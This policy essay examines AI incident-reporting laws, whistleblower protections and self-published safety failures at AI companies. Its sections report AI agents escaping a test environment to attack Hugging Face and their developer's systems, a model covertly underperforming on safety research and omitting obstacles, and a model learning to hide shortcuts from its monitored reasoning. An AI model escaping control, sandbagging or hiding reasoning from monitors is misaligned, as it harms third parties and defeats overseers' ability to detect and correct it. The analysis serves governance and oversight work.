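- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
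- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Under the first three, a company reports only after somebody has suffered serious harm, when the authorities would often know already.

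The EU's definition of a serious incident also centres on harm that has occurred, but it includes serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice gives providers two days to report disruption of infrastructure, its shortest deadline, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. It also requires follow-up reports until the provider has resolved the incident.

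### The attack that California's law did not cover

The Hugging Face attack was the first large test of SB 53. OpenAI was giving its agents a hacking test, for which it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Mission Local reports that the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception clause could apply. It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available to finish the task. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an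 attack on a real company. The last condition, a materially greater risk of catastrophe, is the hardest to meet because it is debatable whether a break-in that did limited damage shows such a risk.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't answer such questions until somebody has investigated, and a report is supposed to start the investigation. NHTSA avoided this problem because a carmaker only has to know whether the system was on and whether, say, an airbag went off. An equivalent trigger for reporting AI incidents might be an agent getting into a computer system it had no permission to use.

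OpenAI asked for something like this on 21 August, when it urged California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover attacks by agents on their own developer. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's agents did that too and gained administrator access to critical systems. OpenAI separately asked for stronger rules on internal security.

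A better definition would still not have produced a prompt report. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly can report late without breaking the rule.

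#### What happened without a report

After the attack became public, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-outs within days of OpenAI's announcement. Publicity therefore had some effect without a reporting law, but only because the victim was a technology company that could detect the attack and chose to announce it.

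Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI decide what outsiders could examine. It invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Although it had noticed irregularities as early as May, it limited their investigation to 18 days of activity. The groups also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, as Duball reported on 2 October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. His office sued the company on 16 November under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not under SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. No court has yet ruled on the allegations,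 but if the figure is right, the attorney general learned more by demanding answers than the state had learned from SB 53.

### Has anyone filed a report?

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page has a portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially. Large developers must also use it, normally every three months, to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. No incident report or summary had become public by early December 2026.

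Companies may have filed reports that the public has not seen. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the office's first annual summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The summary may not settle the matter, because the office will anonymise and combine the information. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a useful description of an incident could easily reveal which company was involved. The office may have to either say very little or break the anonymity it promised.

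### What the AI rules lack

Like the crash order, the state AI laws require companies to report to a public body by a deadline. They differ mainly in what that body can do next. NHTSA can send investigators and order a recall, and California's DMV could suspend a permit. The Office of Emergency Services receives little more than the date of an incident, a short description and the reason it qualifies, and the law gives the office no power to make a developer fix anything. A developer risks a penalty for failing to report, making misleading statements or breaking its own published safety framework, but not for the incident itself.

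Project Zero has no legal powers. Its deadline works because everyone will learn the details of the flaw if the vendor does nothing. SB 53 sets a deadline for reporting an incident but not for fixing the problem. It doesn't provide for publishing the details afterwards, so it lacks the threat that makes software vendors hurry, and it doesn't include the kind of power that made Cruise stop.

The EU's AI rules are closer to the system for automated cars. The European Commission can demand information, require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is no record yet of how it uses them.

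The difference between New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day deadline probably matters less than it seems. NHTSA apparently lost little by dropping its one-day rule, because it could not act that fast. A New York office that received a report within 72 hours but couldn't investigate it would be no more useful than a California office that received it within 15 days.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats the law as a first step and says California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. This approach is reasonable for a law meant mainly to gather evidence, because a state might not want to order changes to a technology it barely understands and could use a few years of reports to write better rules. But the approach depends on receiving reports, and the law's present definition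 of a reportable incident excludes most of the incidents from which a state could learn.

### Should the reports be secret?

Companies will be more candid if they know that a report won't appear in a newspaper or help a competitor. Secrecy also helps security, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat it. If every report became evidence for a lawsuit, developers would have a reason not to look for incidents, the same reason Meta had not to study teenagers. Arnold and Llerena suggest that letting companies combine and anonymise some reports would protect companies that look hard for problems.

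However, only people with permission can read a confidential report. Under SB 53 these can include the governor and the legislature, though even they may receive versions with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). Customers can't use the report to choose a safer product, and other companies can't use it to check whether the same thing happened to them. Independent experts can't examine the company's explanation the way many did after the Hugging Face attack. Limits on sharing can also keep information from other regulators. The DMV learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, and Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting how officials can share companies' assessments of their internal AI use.

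Both older systems publish some information and withhold the rest. NHTSA publishes data on individual crashes, including the company's name, but companies can ask it to keep the description confidential, as Tesla routinely did for years. Project Zero announces within a week of reporting a flaw that the report exists, but withholds the details until users have had time to protect themselves.

An AI regulator could similarly publish the developer's name, the date and the type of incident soon after receiving a report, then release a fuller account once the developer had dealt with the cause or a deadline had passed. This would keep dangerous details private for a while and still let the public see which developers had repeated incidents. It would also penalise developers that report honestly unless auditors or investigators could catch those that don't, which is a good reason to combine it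 with audits like those in Illinois.

A deadline for fixes would be harder to set for AI than for ordinary software. A software vendor can usually patch a single flaw and test whether the patch works. If an AI developer's agents sometimes break out of their test environment, the developer can repair the hole they used within a few days, but may not know how to stop the next model from looking for another. A regulator could require the developer to produce a plan and repeated measurements of that behavior by the deadline, or restrict how it runs the agents until it has a fix.

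## Whistleblower channels and published safety research at AI companies

Many dangers at an AI company fall below the threshold for an incident report, and at first only its staff know about them. The public can learn of them if an employee speaks up or the company publishes its findings. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had a large financial incentive to keep quiet.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

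On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

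Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the next day. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." On 22 May Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of leaked documents. Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had reportedly signed some of the equity terms themselves, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. In two cases OpenAI had given people seven days to decide whether to sign. When one former employee consulted a lawyer instead of signing, the company said it could stop him from selling his shares.

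OpenAI gave way on 23 May, writing to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers and released former staff from it, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong forum post, questioned whether everyone had received the message, since people still bound by the agreement couldn't say so.

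The release came six days after the first article, so Vox's reporting almost certainly caused it. Kwon said the company had been working on a fix as quickly as possible, but former employees heard about the fix only after the second article.

The signed documents helped because they cast doubt on Altman's apology. Without them, OpenAI might have changed the form for future departures and left the old agreements alone. Pressure from its own employees probably made it go further. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and other executives had to answer questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May. Anyone at that meeting might one day have to sign the same papers, and a share sale that February had valued the company at $86 billion.

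The remedy also required little of OpenAI. The company changed a written policy, not a product, so it didn't have to change a model or delay a launch. If it had never cancelled anyone's equity, it gave up only the threat of doing so.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to do four things:

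1. Stop banning criticism about risks, and stop using vested equity to punish it.
2. Provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had done most of the first before the letter appeared. In October 2024 it became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. AIWI links the publication to the controversy over the exit agreements. The letter may have added to that pressure, but nobody has shown how much.

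OpenAI did not grant the fourth request. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists leaking to the media as misconduct, along with taking documents out of the company's computer systems unless the law protects it, and Frances Haugen did both at Facebook.

### What an insider can report now

An insider at an AI company can report through the company's own channel or under a law, and the choice affects which dangers they can raise.

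| Channel | What someone can report | To whom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Misconduct, or any good-faith concern about AI safety | Compliance staff or outside authorities | No formal investigation of safety concerns |
| Anthropic's published policy | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | The officer in charge of that policy | Dangers outside that policy |
| California's SB 53 | Breaches of the act, or catastrophic danger | Attorney general, federal authorities or managers | Lesser dangers that break no law |
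| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Breaches of law, or "substantial and specific" danger | Government or the company | Only a bill |
| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of EU law | The company, authorities and sometimes the public | Dangers that break no EU law |

#### The companies' own policies

OpenAI's policy covers lawful but dangerous conduct, which most whistleblower laws do not. An employee can report weak safeguards or gaps in testing without claiming that anybody broke a rule. However, the procedure for safety concerns is weaker than the one for misconduct. In a misconduct case, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to decide whether somebody broke the law or a policy. For a safety concern, compliance staff and experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leaders or a board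 committee, but OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation. An employee who thinks the right people had all the facts and still made a reckless decision may be unable to take the concern further.

AIWI judged that the January 2026 version at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, but OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving them. SB 53 is a more likely cause of the revision, since it took effect that month and the policy refers to it. Even so, AIWI could not find several of the law's requirements in the policy, including monthly updates to the person who made the report and a yearly notice to staff of their rights. AIWI also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court.

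In December 2025, Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy, covering only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on what safeguards its models need as they become more capable. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the officer in charge of those rules, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The officer may therefore receive a report that calls their own work into question but doesn't name them.

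AIWI also wrote that Anthropic was the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal, which is doubtful because SB 53 was about to take effect. Anthropic had also told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it planned to share more soon, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

Other companies have been less open. In the institute's 2025 company survey, *Whistleblowing policies*, xAI said its policy was not public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies by January 2026 either, according to AIWI. When AIWI campaigned for publication, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, The Information reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also lobbied against laws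 with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

#### California

SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of the act, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. "Covered" employees, a smaller group whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. Exactly who belongs to this group is unclear. The act is part of California's labour code, so it does not protect someone whose employment contract comes under another state's or country's law.

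The danger must be specific and substantial and result from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) gives the same high threshold for catastrophic risk as for incident reports. An OpenAI engineer who foresaw that the company's agents might break into another company's systems would have struggled to show a risk on that scale.

Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, according to the text of the law published by FindLaw. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports.

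Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform their officers and directors at least every quarter, except anyone accused in the report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

SB 53 has no penalty for creating a danger, so it is less clear what the attorney general could do about one that breaks no law. They would need to use another law, such as the public nuisance law California used against OpenAI in November 2026.

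The public will not see the reports themselves, because the act exempts them from public records requests (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of them that leaves out names (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

#### Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have had a similar standard for decades, and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe to meet it. The bill would also cover reports made inside the company and bar contracts that force workers to settle such disputes in private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues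 campaign for these protections (Koch helps to run AIWI) but find significant gaps in the bill.

Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the committee responsible for health and labour. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. Neither version had become law by late August.

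In October 2026, three House members introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the FTC's jurisdiction (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). Such a law might have helped Attaullah Baig, who lost his case because he had not plausibly reported fraud or a securities violation at WhatsApp.

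#### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, under conditions that OpenAI's policy lists in an appendix for European staff. The person must have already reported the problem without getting appropriate action in time, or must reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that evidence would disappear.

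The directive covers breaches of EU law, not dangers that break no law. This limit matters less for the most powerful models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. An engineer in Paris could therefore present a neglected danger as a possible breach, while an engineer in Texas could not. The European Commission opened an anonymous online tool for reports about the AI Act in November 2025, and the directive was due to protect people who make such reports from August 2026.

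### Do internal channels work?

No leading AI company regularly publishes figures on how many reports its channel receives and what happens to them. The best evidence comes from other industries. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to the hotlines of more than 1,000 American public companies. NAVEX Global, which runs the hotlines, supplied the data. (Anthropic uses NAVEX for anonymous reports too.)

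Companies that received more internal whistleblowing reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for both. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which describes an earlier draft of the research, links an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use to 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements.

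Companies with more hotline reports had fewer lawsuits, which counts against the common assumption that a busy hotline means a badly run company. Stubben and Welch think managers used the reports to deal with problems before they reached court. But the study was observational, and a well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Fewer lawsuits also needn't mean less harm, since a company that learns of a problem early could use the time to prepare its defence.

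NAVEX, which sells whistleblower hotlines, described Stubben and Welch's findings more favourably than the researchers did. NAVEX Global's *Strength in Numbers* (2018) reports that companies with busier hotlines had fewer complaints to an outside regulator. Stubben and Welch wrote in their own summary that they found no association between hotline use and external whistleblowing.

Most of the hotline reports were also about other matters. About 55% concerned harassment, discrimination and other personnel issues, and another 8% concerned workplace safety, which usually means hazards to staff rather than the public. According to NAVEX, the computer industry received 5.55 reports per 1,000 employees, against 26.01 for utilities. At the computer industry's rate, an AI company with 4,000 staff would receive about 22 reports a year, perhaps a dozen of them about personnel. Even if AI companies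 published their numbers, it would take years to learn much about how they handle warnings about dangerous models.

People who report also risk retaliation. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of the whistleblowers in successful cases in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups, so they don't give a rate of retaliation. Part of the difference arises because a company can't punish someone for a tip to a regulator that it doesn't know about. People who report only internally also have less legal protection, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the law behind the SEC's reward programme protects them from retaliation only if they have also gone to the SEC.

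Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whichever account is true, colleagues with similar concerns may have decided not to raise them.

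### When companies publish their own failures

Employees don't need to leak a finding that the company publishes itself. In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Google each published an account of a problem with its models, and Anthropic let outsiders review how much AI was speeding up its research.

#### OpenAI and the safety research tasks

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November, reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. Staff had seen the model invent obstacles and abandon working solutions. To measure this, they gave it matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when they described the work as research to make AI more capable, and about 10% when they called it safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no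 difference.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But the model appeared to cooperate, and OpenAI's monitoring software mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company did not find the exact cause.

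This makes a specific fix difficult. OpenAI's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding tool, Codex, that substantially reduced these omissions. That is a product change with a measured effect, but it addresses a related fault rather than the original gap. To find out whether that gap had closed, OpenAI would have to repeat the matched tasks on each new model and publish the results.

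#### Google's misplaced penalty

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for signs of misbehaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October, Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. It had learned, at least in part, to leave them out of its reasoning, so the drop in open discussion would, on its own, have made the training look successful.

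Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The penalty reached the reasoning by accident, which suggests that Google already meant to keep the two separate before the mistake. Publishing the mistake may be more useful to other developers, who can easily check their own training for it. It is not known whether any have done so.

#### METR's review of Anthropic

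METR had more access than most outside reviewers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, the group used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

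Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the evidence could help other developers go faster. That concern is plausible and differs from fear of lawsuits, but the effect on the public is similar, because METR could share its conclusion but not show people why it was right.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR's review contributed, but Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also already knew what was in its own data, so it may have reached the decision before METR published.

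Anthropic announced a larger change on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and nothing public ties it to METR's findings. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

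### Could lawsuits stop companies publishing?

Meta's lawyers restricted research on teenagers partly because it could be used in court, and AI companies now face lawsuits too. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Internal warnings could also be used in court. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see a hotline as a liability because it creates records that the other side in a lawsuit could demand.

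Lawsuits have not stopped publication so far. When OpenAI described how its model had quietly done bad work, California was already investigating the company and several other states had sued it. This is weak evidence that lawsuits don't deter disclosure, because the bad work mainly harmed OpenAI, and a plaintiff would struggle to show an injury from it or from Google's misplaced penalty. A finding that a chatbot gave dangerous advice to suicidal teenagers would carry far more legal risk. After the Raine family sued it, OpenAI published an estimate of how many users discussed suicide, but the estimate did not show how often ChatGPT answered them badly.

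Companies may be less open where the legal risk is greater. California alleges that OpenAI withheld details of some of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. OpenAI could have had reasons other than legal risk, such as security.

Whether publishing a finding saves a company money depends largely on how likely the finding is to come out anyway. Suppose a company would lose $50 million in court if it hid a finding that lawyers later discovered, but $5 million if it had published the finding at the time. Publishing is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is above 10%. A company that already has to hand over documents in several cases probably faces a much higher chance. But silence could still be cheaper if publishing would attract lawsuits that nobody would otherwise bring.

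Legislators could change this calculation by protecting safety research from use in court. American law already does something similar for repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a company's later fix to prove that the company was negligent or that its product was defective. But the rule doesn't protect the research that found the fault.

Protecting all internal safety research would have kept Meta's Instagram studies out of court, and without them the states could hardly have shown what the company knew about teenagers. People injured by an AI product would lose the same kind of evidence, while the company could still use the research to improve its defence.

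A narrower law could protect only what a company publishes. Plaintiffs could still obtain the underlying documents, so the law would do them little harm but also give companies little reassurance.

Courts could instead leave the evidence available but reduce penalties for a company that promptly published a problem and fixed it. The state would lose money if the reduction applied to fines, and injured people would lose money if it applied to compensation. The rule would also encourage companies to publish the problems they had solved and stay quiet about the rest. OpenAI hadn't found the cause of GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research when it published, so it would have earned no reduction.
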